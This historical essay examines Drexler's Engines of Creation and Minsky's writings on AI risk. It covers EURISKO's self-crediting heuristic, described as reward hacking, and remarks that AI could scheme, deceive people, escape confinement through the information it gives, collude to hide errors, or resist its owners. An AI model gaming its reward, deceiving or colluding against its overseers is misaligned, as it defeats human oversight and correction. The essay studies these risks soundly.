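The best-known sceptic of the time was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that nobody could ever program a digital computer to do the full range of human intellectual work. Drexler called this "loosely reasoned" but replied as if it might be true. He wrote that automated engineering does not require what Dreyfus considers genuine intelligence. This is the more useful of his two replies, because it lets him set aside the question of what real thinking is. He also argued that an engineer who simulated every cell in a brain would not have to program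 thought at all. That reply assumes the simulation would reproduce whatever Dreyfus thought programs would lack.

### Technical AI before social AI

Drexler divided AI into technical AI, which deals with the physical world, and social AI, which deals with human minds. Work on technical AI leads towards automated engineering, in which a computer turns a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. Work on social AI leads towards a machine that can pass the Turing test by holding a conversation so well that a judge can't tell it from a person.

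Drexler expected technical AI to matter sooner than AI that could pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Turing test, a machine must have knowledge and intelligence and must also imitate the human kind, which is harder. A design program can be entirely alien if its designs work. Computers were already helping engineers to draw parts, calculate stresses and lay out circuits on chips, so small, profitable steps could lead from existing products to automated design, but not to a machine that conversed convincingly. Automated engineering would also have a greater effect on the race to build assemblers, which was Drexler's main concern.

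Drexler admitted in his notes that the distinction is less clear than it looks. He wrote that the two kinds of ability might grow from a common basis, and that people trying to make technical AI useful would inevitably try to make it understand human speech and desires. Today's chatbots fit this note better than his forecast, because they learned both to converse fluently and to write computer code largely from human writing.

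Drexler warned specifically about social AI in another endnote, which many readers would have missed. A machine that could pass the Turing test would have to plan and set goals as a person does, so it would be able to "plot and scheme", perhaps to persuade people to give it more information and abilities. Its makers would have to design it to understand and deceive people, but they might not give it strict ethical standards. He left the remedy to chapter 11, on how to build AI that people can trust.

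### EURISKO

Drexler's main evidence that a computer could do creative design was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. It grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician). The journalist George Johnson wrote in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples. Applying it to divisors led AM to the numbers that have only two, the primes.

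AM became much less productive after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were poorly suited to arithmetic, which AM was now exploring, so he decided that his next program should be able to improve its own heuristics.

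This turned out to be much harder than he had expected. Lenat (1983) explained in *EURISKO* that AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of code in LISP, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a changed piece of code often stood for a sensible new mathematical idea. The same changes made to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, or something worse. Lenat solved this by breaking each heuristic into dozens of labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions, creator, worth and so on. Small changes to the slots usually produced a meaningful new rule. The program's inventiveness thus owed a great deal to how a person had laid out the material it varied.

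EURISKO's most famous success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, held in California over the July 4 weekend of 1981. Each player designed a fleet of up to about a hundred futuristic warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, making some fifty choices per ship about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Lenat described 146 concepts from the game to the program, which then tested fleets against each other in simulated battles. Energy guns, for example, started with a rating of 500 out of 1,000, which fell to 100 after the battles showed that a ship could easily carry enough armour to resist them.

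After some 10,000 battles, EURISKO had arrived at a fleet of ninety-six ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. According to Johnson, most of the human players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle, the opponent destroyed fifty of EURISKO's ships but lost all but one of its own. EURISKO's fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. That idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while everything around it sank. Lenat won again in 1982, under changed rules, and stayed away in 1983 after the organisers told him that another win would end the tournaments.

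Lenat let Eurisko run overnight, and in the morning he encouraged its most promising ideas and weeded out mistakes that would have wasted huge amounts of time. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. Drexler reported this split and drew the moderate conclusion that engineers and programs would work as partners, with the programs gradually taking over more of the work.

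Johnson also reported an episode that now looks at least as important as the victory. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a newly created heuristic kept rising, although it did nothing useful. It searched for new concepts with high ratings and wrote its own name into the slot that recorded their creator. EURISKO evidently raised the rating of any heuristic credited with valuable discoveries, so this one gained by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. No one had intended this, and the heuristic needed no motive. It survived because EURISKO selected for recorded credit, which was only a stand-in for usefulness. AI researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking.

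Drexler does not mention this rule in his notes on EURISKO. He singles out the shortcoming Lenat considered most serious, the program's limited ability to invent new ways of representing new information.

EURISKO's tournament victories are hard to doubt, because they came at a public event against human opponents. The 60/40 division of labour is much less certain, because it rests on Lenat's own account and he gave no method for arriving at the figures. Sceptics have complained that he did not share the program and that nobody reproduced its other reported successes. One of these, a new design for a memory cell, was of doubtful use, since Lenat wrote that it would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

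More recently, *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, announced that the source code of AM had turned up in public archives, possibly along with EURISKO and its Traveller material. Working code would let other people see what the program could do on its own. It would not show what Lenat kept or threw away each morning in 1981, so the exact split of credit between him and the program will probably never be known.

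Traveller was also unusually well suited to a program of this kind because the rules were complete, the simulator could test any fleet, and the winner was clear. A molecular engineer doesn't have these advantages. Drexler noted that fairly simple simulations would do for most parts of a molecular machine, but that modeling how an assembler's tools form and break bonds would require quantum calculations, which take much more computation. Smalley and other chemists later attacked this part of the design.

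### How AI and assemblers would speed each other up

Drexler joined the two technologies in a loop. Automated engineering would come first, on ordinary computers, and would help people design molecular machines. They could start designing these machines long before anyone could build one, a practice Drexler called "design ahead". He imagined engineers agreeing on the abilities of a standard assembler and filling a library with designs it could make. When the first crude assembler arrived, they would use it to build the standard one, which could build everything in the library.

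The library would include nanocomputers, and AI programs running on them would design still better hardware. Drexler thought experiments need not slow these programs very much, because a molecular arm could move about a million times as fast as a human arm, allowing laboratory work to keep pace with design. He therefore expected an "unusually abrupt change" in technology, economics and world affairs, and he thought good AI would make it more abrupt by enlarging the library.

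The first part of the loop has partly come true. Two developers of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts how natural proteins fold, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Baker. The second part, in which assemblers lead to faster AI, has not begun because assemblers don't exist, though computers and AI have improved enormously without them.

### A million times faster than a brain

To estimate how fast AI might become, Drexler compared the parts of a brain with electronic parts. A synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell signals to another, responds in roughly a thousandth of a second. Experimental transistors in the mid-1980s could switch in slightly over 12 trillionths of a second. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and signals in a wire travel about a million times faster. In round numbers:

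$$\text{switching: }\frac{10^{-3}\ \text{s}}{1.2\times10^{-11}\ \text{s}}\approx 8\times10^{7}\qquad\qquad \text{signals: }\frac{10^{8}\ \text{m/s}}{10^{2}\ \text{m/s}}=10^{6}$$

Signal speed limits how fast a device can run, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals in the brain, so an electronic copy of a brain would run about a million times faster than the original.

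A synapse does more than a switch, since it changes as the brain learns. Drexler allowed for this by giving every synapse its own nanocomputer to adjust it. With about $10^{15}$ synapses and 0.0003 cubic micrometres for each nanocomputer, these would occupy:

$$10^{15}\times 0.0003\ \mu\text{m}^3 = 3\times10^{11}\ \mu\text{m}^3 = 0.3\ \text{cm}^3$$

He allowed the same amount of space for memory. The wiring would add only about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre, because the wires could be a hundred times thinner than nerve fibres. The whole device would fit in a cubic centimetre, whereas a brain fills a box about ten centimetres across. Signals would travel a tenth as far, which raises the possible speed to ten million times that of a brain.

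Drexler returned to a millionfold speedup because of heat. A device that thinks a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times as much heat would need some fifteen megawatts. He pictured the device as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with cooling water rushing through it. He thought the heat figure might well be too high, since copper conducts electricity about forty million times better than nerve cells do. An engineer who works eight hours every day works about 10.5 million seconds a year, so the device would do a year's design work in about ten seconds and several centuries' worth in an hour.

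The physics in this estimate is reasonable, and in places cautious. The weakest step is from a fast device to a fast engineer, because faster hardware does not supply the software. AM, for example, would still have stopped producing good ideas on a computer a million times faster, only a million times sooner.

Drexler answered that if nobody could work out how to program intelligence, virus-sized machines could map a brain in detail, and engineers could build a device that worked the same way without understanding how it thought. But those machines would be products of nanotechnology, so brain simulation could speed up AI after assemblers arrived but could not help anyone build the first ones. The loop has to start with a program that can already do engineering. Drexler's best evidence for such a program was EURISKO, with Lenat doing about 60 percent of the work.

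In 2006, Drexler wrote that computer power had grown 10,000-fold in the twenty years since the book came out, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". He wasn't reviewing his old estimate, but this is strong evidence against any simple reading of it. Hardware still turned out to matter a good deal. The neural networks behind the advances of the next two decades used some ideas that were already old in 2006, but needed far more computing power to produce those advances.

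### Which of these ideas came from Minsky

Drexler was generous with credit in his notes, so it is possible to trace most of the borrowed ideas to a particular person.

| Idea | Whom Drexler credits | Its part in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators, and ideas ("memes") that spread and evolve like genes | Richard Dawkins | Explains how variation and selection create order |
| Testing actions on a model in the head | Daniel Dennett | Leads from trial and error to thought |
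| The society of mind | Marvin Minsky | Explains how simple parts can make up a mind |
| Programs that evolve their own heuristics | Douglas Lenat | Shows that computers can produce new designs |
| The scientific community as a pattern for AI | William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt | Supports later chapters on trustworthy AI and on settling disputes over facts |

Drexler's debt to Minsky is unusually well documented. *The Society of Mind* had not yet come out when Drexler wrote his notes, but he said he had reviewed much of it in manuscript. The acknowledgments show that Minsky had also commented on drafts of Drexler's work. At least one idea certainly passed from Minsky to Drexler. Drexler recommended *The Society of Mind* again in his notes to chapters 10 and 11, for its account of consciousness and for the idea that intelligence involves many mental parts.

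In chapter 5, Drexler used Minsky's society of mind to make thinking seem less mysterious. On this view, a person who feels torn between two courses of action, or blurts out the wrong word, is noticing a disagreement among the mind's many agents. Drexler then suggested that Dawkins's memes are agents that the mind acquires through teaching or imitation.

This picture is useful, but little else in the chapter depends on it. Drexler drew on Dawkins and Dennett for his evolutionary argument, on Lenat for EURISKO, and on electronics and brain science for his speed estimate. He does not credit Minsky with the loop between AI and assemblers. Some other help came from the MIT laboratory that Minsky had co-founded, which published Kornfeld and Hewitt's paper as a memo.

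### The loop and Good's intelligence explosion

Drexler's loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but Good expected the machines to become more intelligent on each round. In Drexler's estimate, the mind can stay the same while its hardware gets faster, until signal speed and heat prevent further gains. He also considered running many minds together, citing a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that anyone who could put one mind in a metal skull could put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. These engineers would be faster and more numerous, though not necessarily cleverer. The practical difference from Good's scenario might be small, since a team that does centuries of work in an hour could spend some of that hour designing better AI.

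EURISKO was closer to Good's idea because it modified its own rules. It also made some parts of its own code more efficient. But Lenat also wanted the program to rewrite its control code, the part that decides what to do next, and he reported that this "always resulted in bugs".

There is no documentary link from Good to *Engines of Creation*. Drexler's notes cite Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, but they don't mention Good. Notes to a popular book don't list everything its author had read, and Drexler could easily have heard the idea at MIT without knowing where it came from. Readers of the book in the late 1980s could likewise have come to expect machines to speed up their own improvement without having heard of Good.

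## What the book says could go wrong, and its remedies

Drexler set out the dangers in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction", and his strategy for surviving them in chapter 12. Both chapters depend on his calculation in chapter 4 of how quickly a self-copying machine can multiply.

### How fast replicators multiply

Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. If it can place a million atoms a second, it needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. Bacteria divide at roughly that speed in good conditions. The two machines then build two more, the four build another four, and so on. Ten hours allow 36 doublings:

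$$2^{36} = 68{,}719{,}476{,}736 \approx 69\ \text{billion}$$

At this point the replicators would weigh only about a milligram. If the doubling continued, they would weigh a tonne within a day and more than the Earth within two.

They could not do this, and Drexler noted that the bottle would run dry long before then. Energy would also run short. If building a kilogram of replicators took 10 million joules, about what half a kilogram of dry wood releases when burned, a tonne of replicators doubling every 1,000 seconds would use 10 million watts. Full sunlight supplies about 1,000 watts per square metre, so the tonne would need at least a hectare of it, and two hectares 17 minutes later. Replicators that ate plants could draw on stored energy and grow faster, but only until they had eaten the plants within reach.

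Heat also limits replicators. A heap twice as wide produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to lose it from, so the machines in the middle must slow down or overheat. Real replicators would therefore double freely for a short time, then spread only as fast as they could reach fresh food or light. They could not reach a planet's weight in two days, but this is not very reassuring, since grass and bacteria have covered most of the Earth despite the same limits.

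### Gray goo and two other dangers

In chapter 11, Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People who followed nanotechnology already called this the gray goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

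*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* prefers the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole living environment. It also shows that the fear long predates Drexler, since writers had imagined self-copying machines displacing life in every decade since the 1910s. But the survey credits *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying machines of molecular size.

The second danger was advanced AI. Drexler wrote that if people failed to prepare, AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to "displace us", depending on their natures and goals. He did not claim that such machines would be hostile or would inevitably take over.

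The third danger was the state. Even tyrants have always had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive, because they needed workers and soldiers. A government with replicators and advanced AI would need neither. Drexler warned in chapter 13 that a world of such totalitarian states "might well discard most of the population".

This danger differs from gray goo and runaway AI because it requires machines that do exactly what their owners tell them. A perfect way to control AI would remove the danger of runaway AI but could make this one worse. Much of Drexler's strategy therefore concerns who should hold the power and how others could restrain them.

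### Whether one argument covers both machines

Drexler used much the same evolutionary argument for replicators and for AI. Evolution by small changes has left living things stuck with DNA, protein and slow nerve cells. Human ideas evolve faster and can make bigger jumps, so the machines people design will eventually surpass living bodies and brains. The better competitors may then drive out the worse. Competing well doesn't make something valuable, so a world full of the winners could be worthless.

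The argument works well for replicators. A replicator that has food, energy and room makes more replicators, even if no one gave it a goal. It doesn't need to evolve to be dangerous, since a single bad design would be enough.

The argument about AI needs a further premise, because a system can be good at thinking without tending to spread. An AI system might seek power because its goals require resources, or people might keep copying the systems that bring them the most money or military strength. Drexler's qualification about natures and goals allows for the first possibility, and his account of competition between states supports the second.

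Selection by people can also make organisms more useful to people, as it has with wheat and sheep, which farmers have spread across the world. But people select for what they can observe, which may not be what they want. In EURISKO, for example, one rule did well because it was credited with other rules' discoveries. The evolutionary argument is a good reason to worry about which AI systems people will favour, but it doesn't establish that those systems will displace anyone.

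The two technologies also differ greatly in complexity. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that even a robot for repairing cells would need at most a billion computing operations a second, while a machine equal to a human mind would need at least ten thousand times as many. Minsky gave the survey an unusually low estimate of how much a mind has to store. He thought a person might need 10 to 100 million "knowledge units", which would take up a few hundred megabytes and fit on a CD. Even so, the survey concludes that replicators are far simpler, and that the first ones would probably carry no AI and arrive long before human-level AI.

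They found support for this order in the history of life. The first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion. Engineers have so far worked in the reverse order, because AI developers could use computers that factories already made. A program can also spread to millions of machines without building any of them, so the limits on gray goo are a poor guide to how fast AI could spread.

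### Why Drexler did not call for a halt

Drexler took seriously the idea of stopping the research to avoid such dangers, but he rejected it. He argued that if careful researchers gave up the work, others would do it, and that if the public persuaded a democracy to ban it, a more repressive state would take the lead. He called such a ban unilateral disarmament "in a situation where resistance cannot work", since an aggressor with these technologies could seize and rule even a nation of determined guerrillas.

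He thought a worldwide treaty was more promising but still almost impossible, for two reasons. First, nuclear weapons need rare materials, which makes them fairly easy to define and ban. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, by small steps that each bring their own profits and medical benefits, so nobody could say where to stop. Second, inspectors could not find microscopic replicators or intangible software. He asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

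The point about small steps has held up well for AI. The hacker in the basement has proved less typical, because developers train the most powerful systems in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore have more to look for than Drexler expected, unless better methods let people train similar systems on much smaller machines.

Conquest would be worse than a treaty. One power would have to occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever, and nobody could be sure that power would give up its own research. Racing ahead in secret would be no safer, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could.

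Drexler also doubted that a balance of power would last, because with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". In theory, replicators could double 86 times in a day, turning one machine into nearly $10^{26}$, but a country could not get that far ahead, for the same reasons that gray goo could not outweigh the Earth. Its lead would depend on how much material and energy each side could use in a day, so a single day would matter much less than the doubling suggests.

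Drexler still thought opposition could be useful. He wanted activists to press for selective delays, which would hold back particular threats until defences were ready.

### Buying time

Drexler proposed several ways for the first builders of assemblers to gain time. One was the limited assembler, which could make only approved products, so that people could have the benefits of assemblers without owning an unrestricted one. But these limits would not stop someone with enough skill from building an unrestricted assembler.

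People would also need somewhere to invent new products, so Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory, which would be about the size of a thumb and plug into a home computer. The user would move simulated molecules on a screen with a joystick while a real molecular arm inside copied the movements. The working space would be no wider than a human hair but have room for millions of assemblers.

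Layers of sensors and a shell of diamond would surround this space. If anything pierced the sensors from either side, a small charge of metal and oxidizer would burn almost as hot as the surface of the Sun and destroy the contents, while the diamond contained the blast. Engineers could then test even "voracious replicators" safely, and children could build with atoms as they would with a construction set. After a public review, limited assemblers could make the safe inventions for use outside.

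The laboratory would keep matter in but let information out, because otherwise it would be useless. A hobbyist could therefore develop a deadly design inside it, save the instructions, and wait for access to an unlimited assembler. Confinement is even less suited to AI, because an AI system can do harm through the information it gives people. Vinge later argued that confining an AI would not work.

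Drexler's third delaying tactic was to hide how the first assemblers had been made. Different groups would work on different parts, so that hardly anyone knew the whole process. Because the protein machines used at the start would soon be obsolete, destroying their designs would not slow the people already ahead, but would make it harder for others to follow. Drexler admitted that this could only delay independent development. Preventing it forever would take policing on a totalitarian scale, which he considered about as dangerous as the development it was meant to stop.

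### Who would be in front

All these tactics assume that the people who develop assemblers first will use them responsibly. Drexler called these developers the leading force, and in 1986 he thought the democracies together already were one. He wanted them to keep a comfortable lead, because people who thought they were losing the race might panic and take risks. The democracies would use the time this lead gave them to build defences under institutions with checks and balances, open to public scrutiny.

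This openness conflicts with destroying the records. A government that wants its rivals' trust has to show them what it is doing, but the most reassuring evidence might be what it wants to hide. Drexler hoped to manage this by letting outsiders inspect what a system would do without showing them how to make it. He also suggested inviting the Soviet Union to take part, and pointed out that it had flown a joint space mission with the United States in the 1970s.

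The two chapters conflict more seriously over how the leader in an arms race would treat its rivals. In chapter 12 Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, but in chapter 11 he had predicted that if the outcome of a race was in doubt, the leading force would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. A rival government that read both chapters would have good reason to fear the democracies if they were ahead.

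Mark Gubrud made this objection in a paper on nanotechnology and international security archived by the Foresight Institute. He argued that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war, and called instead for an international system of arms control, verification and collective security. But he conceded that such a system would require unprecedented cooperation and restraint, and could collapse if countries kept threatening each other. Gubrud found a weakness in Drexler's plan, but his own plan depended on the kind of agreement that Drexler considered almost impossible.

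Drexler thought good institutions did not require exceptional people. He wrote that a dozen people had walked on the Moon even though no single person ever learned how to get there. He thought laziness might be a greater danger than wickedness or stupidity.

### Active shields

Limited assemblers and secrecy would eventually fail, so the plan needed a permanent defence. Drexler called it an active shield, an automatic system that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He thought the defence had to be active because no fixed wall could hold against organised malice on a large scale.

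Drexler proposed developing shields through competition, much as EURISKO had developed its fleets. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would build attackers and defenders and set them against each other in sealed laboratories. The best shields would later undergo trials in Earth-like environments in space.

Drexler could not describe a working shield, but he gave several reasons to think one was possible. Cells have resisted viruses through a billion years of competition. Defenders also fight on home ground, with supplies and local knowledge. If the leading force stayed in control, its shields would face only what an attacker could build in secret. And if automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, the defence could do a million years of engineering in one year.

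The comparison with the immune system also suggests ways the shield could fail. The species alive today are the ones whose defences were good enough, and many individuals died along the way. New diseases have killed huge numbers of people who had no resistance, and a newly designed replicator would be new to everyone. Immune systems sometimes attack their own bodies, and a worldwide shield with a similar fault would itself be a disaster. The million-year lead depends on very powerful AI, which someone would have to make trustworthy before the shield existed.

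The novelist John Robert Marlow, writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004), called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He admitted that thinking of something better was much harder, and described his own alternative, the "superswarm option", as insane in its own way. Active shields have remained an idea in Drexler's circle. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a much later book chapter from the Foresight Institute, has the heading "Multipolar Active Shields", and "multipolar" suggests a world with several centres of power instead of one leading force.

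Drexler used the same term for a defence against nuclear missiles, while the United States was planning weapons in space. His system would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and could not identify which side had launched them. No general would command it from day to day. Because it could not attack anyone, both sides could benefit from it. He was less sure that anyone could build it before assemblers arrived, but thought trying would provide useful practice.

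### Safety in numbers

Drexler's general answer to unreliable machines was redundancy. He illustrated it with a suspension bridge that needs five cables. Each cable breaks about once a year, and workers take a day to replace it. With exactly five cables, the bridge would fall every 73 days on average.

Now add one spare. The bridge falls only if a second cable breaks while the first is still under repair. Six cables can break first, each with a chance of 1/365 on any day, and each of the remaining five then has a chance of 1/365 of breaking during the repair:

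$$\frac{6}{365}\times\frac{5}{365}=\frac{30}{133{,}225}\approx 0.000225\ \text{failures a day}$$

This comes to one collapse in about 4,440 days, or 12 years, so a single spare makes the bridge last sixty times as long. The web edition of the book records an objection to Drexler's mathematics here, and the figure depends on how one counts. If the bridge falls only when two cables break on the same calendar day, for instance, the average rises to 24 years. Either way, the spare helps a great deal. A seventh cable would raise the average from 12 years to nearly 1,300.

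These figures hold only if the cables break independently. Suppose a storm strong enough to snap every cable arrives once every twenty years on average. The seven-cable bridge would then last less than twenty years on average, and adding more cables would hardly help.

Drexler advised engineers who wanted a reliable link between two islands to build different kinds of crossing, such as a second bridge, a tunnel and a ferry, instead of only adding cables to the first bridge. For software, he pointed to researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had several programmers solve the same problem separately and then took a vote among the programs' answers. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs.

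Drexler hoped to make AI trustworthy in a similar way. Kornfeld and Hewitt had modeled AI on the scientific community, where some members propose ideas and others try to refute them. AI systems with different designs could check one another, so that no single one had to be perfect. This depends on the systems making different mistakes. Drexler was also encouraged by the way some institutions, such as courts, control others. He returned to this approach decades later in his work on AI safety.

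### The experiment with 27 programs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people working separately would still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

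Knight and Leveson gave their students a specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before they accepted it.

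Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99 percent of the time.

To see whether the failures were independent, the researchers calculated how often two or more programs should fail together by chance. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chance that none fails is $P_0=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$. They worked out the chance $P_1$ that exactly one fails in the same way, which leaves:

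$$P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$$

With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 shared failures in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the two numbers in standard deviations, the usual size of chance variation:

$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}=100.51$$

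Here $n$ is the number of tests and $K$ is the number of shared failures. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

The mistakes help to explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. This error caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

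About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not fully explain them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several shared faults.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They had tested one fairly small problem, mostly with people who had little professional experience. They also counted programs as failing together when they gave different wrong answers, some of which a vote might have caught.

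Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They noted that even John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis, who favoured the method and had studied it at UCLA, had already found 21 related faults in an experiment of their own.

Critical systems must also fail so rarely that no one can test them for long enough. For example, if a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours of testing. Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak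 for engineers to assume it. An active shield would have to be at least as reliable as these systems, and would also face attackers looking for the one case its designers had missed.

These results weaken Drexler's case for AI systems that check one another, but they do not refute it. Several checkers will usually catch more errors than one. But multiplying their failure rates together can understate the chance that they all fail, and developing them separately will not by itself make them different enough. Knight and Leveson recommended doing what hardware engineers already did, looking for ways all the copies might fail together and changing the designs to prevent them. AI adds a difficulty that their experiment did not cover, because AI systems might cooperate to hide a mistake, which the student programs could not do.

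The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models can write them cheaply. The extra versions are useful only if they don't all contain the same errors. A single model may repeat an error in every version it writes, and models trained on similar text may all reproduce the errors in that text.

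### Drexler's second thoughts about gray goo

Drexler later decided that self-copying machines were unnecessary. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that desktop factories, which he now preferred to assemblers, could do the work more simply. Such a factory could make the parts for another when someone told it to, but it would not need to find its own food or survive outdoors. Drexler made the same point in a 2006 letter published with the anniversary edition of his book.

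This makes an accident much less likely. A small fault can't turn a factory that depends on prepared chemicals and outside instructions into gray goo. Drexler still accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, although nobody could build them with the tools of 2004. Someone might one day design one as a weapon, so there was still a case for a defence, even though the ordinary reason for building replicators had gone.

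Drexler (2004) also complained, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that fears of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from research and from strategic competition between countries. The complaint was partly fair, since *Engines of Creation* gives far more space to rival states and trustworthy institutions than to grey goo. But the book also says that artificial bacteria could reduce the living world to dust in days, and readers could understand it correctly and still find that warning more memorable than its proposals for institutions.

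## What Minsky himself said about dangerous machines

Minsky's foreword to *Engines of Creation* does not mention danger, but he had already written a warning about intelligent machines in his afterword to *True Names*, a science fiction novella by Vernor Vinge. He returned to the subject later, though some of those remarks survive only in other people's accounts. On the whole, he worried about a different danger from the ones in Drexler's book.

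### The afterword to *True Names*

In *True Names*, Vinge imagined people who plug their minds into a worldwide computer network and experience it as a land of magic. Their enemy, the Mailman, is taking over the network. He communicates only by teleprinter, with long delays, so the heroes suspect that he is far out in space. He is actually a program from a National Security Agency project to automate the protection of computer systems. Managers cancelled the project, but someone left a copy running. The program needs hours of computing for a few seconds of self-awareness. Because it was designed to protect systems, it has been taking over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners.

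In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) responded to the story by asking how people cope with things they don't understand. He described his online copy as "considerably revised", but the printed text already contains the same warnings. *StillTrueNames*, an online note about a 2001 reprint, dates the afterword to 1983. However, the printed text mentions the Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984, so Minsky's own date of October 1984 is more likely.

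Minsky's argument started with programming. Programmers had to spell out every step in a stiff, formal language, but he expected that people would instead show what they wanted through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this because users care about what a program does, not how it works, but he thought it carried serious risks.

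One was self-deception. People like to think they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky objected that this assumes a single self in the middle of the mind with pure wishes, and in his theory of the society of mind there is no such self. In the revised version he added, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." If he was right, a better way of giving instructions would not be enough, because the person giving them may have no settled wish to express.

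Minsky also saw a risk in letting servants, programmed or not, choose their own methods. The more methods a servant can use, the more ways a request can go wrong, and the owner may find out too late. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and get it by a means they would never have allowed, as compensation for their son's death.

Minsky called the last risk the "ultimate" one. He thought people would eventually design programs that made themselves more and more powerful. People would do this partly for the power and partly to avoid having to work out what they wanted. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would then be enough for such machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. His examples included the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, whose purpose is to protect people from themselves, and HAL,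 the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*.

This combines the idea of self-improving machines, which Good had described in 1965, with the old problem of the careless wish. If an ordinary program misreads a request, its owner can usually stop it and try again. If the program has become much more powerful than its owner, the owner may not be able to, even if the program isn't hostile.

Minsky listed the Mailman among his examples as a machine with "motives of its very own". The story fits his warning about servants better, because one of the heroes explains at the end that the Mailman was only doing what it was designed to do.

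All these examples come from fiction, where the author decides how things turn out, so they illustrate the danger without showing that it is likely. EURISKO's self-crediting rule was already a small real example. Minsky blamed careless design but didn't otherwise explain how a machine would come to have its own goals.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known warning credited to Minsky is that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that Minsky "once suggested" this, but they gave no date or occasion.

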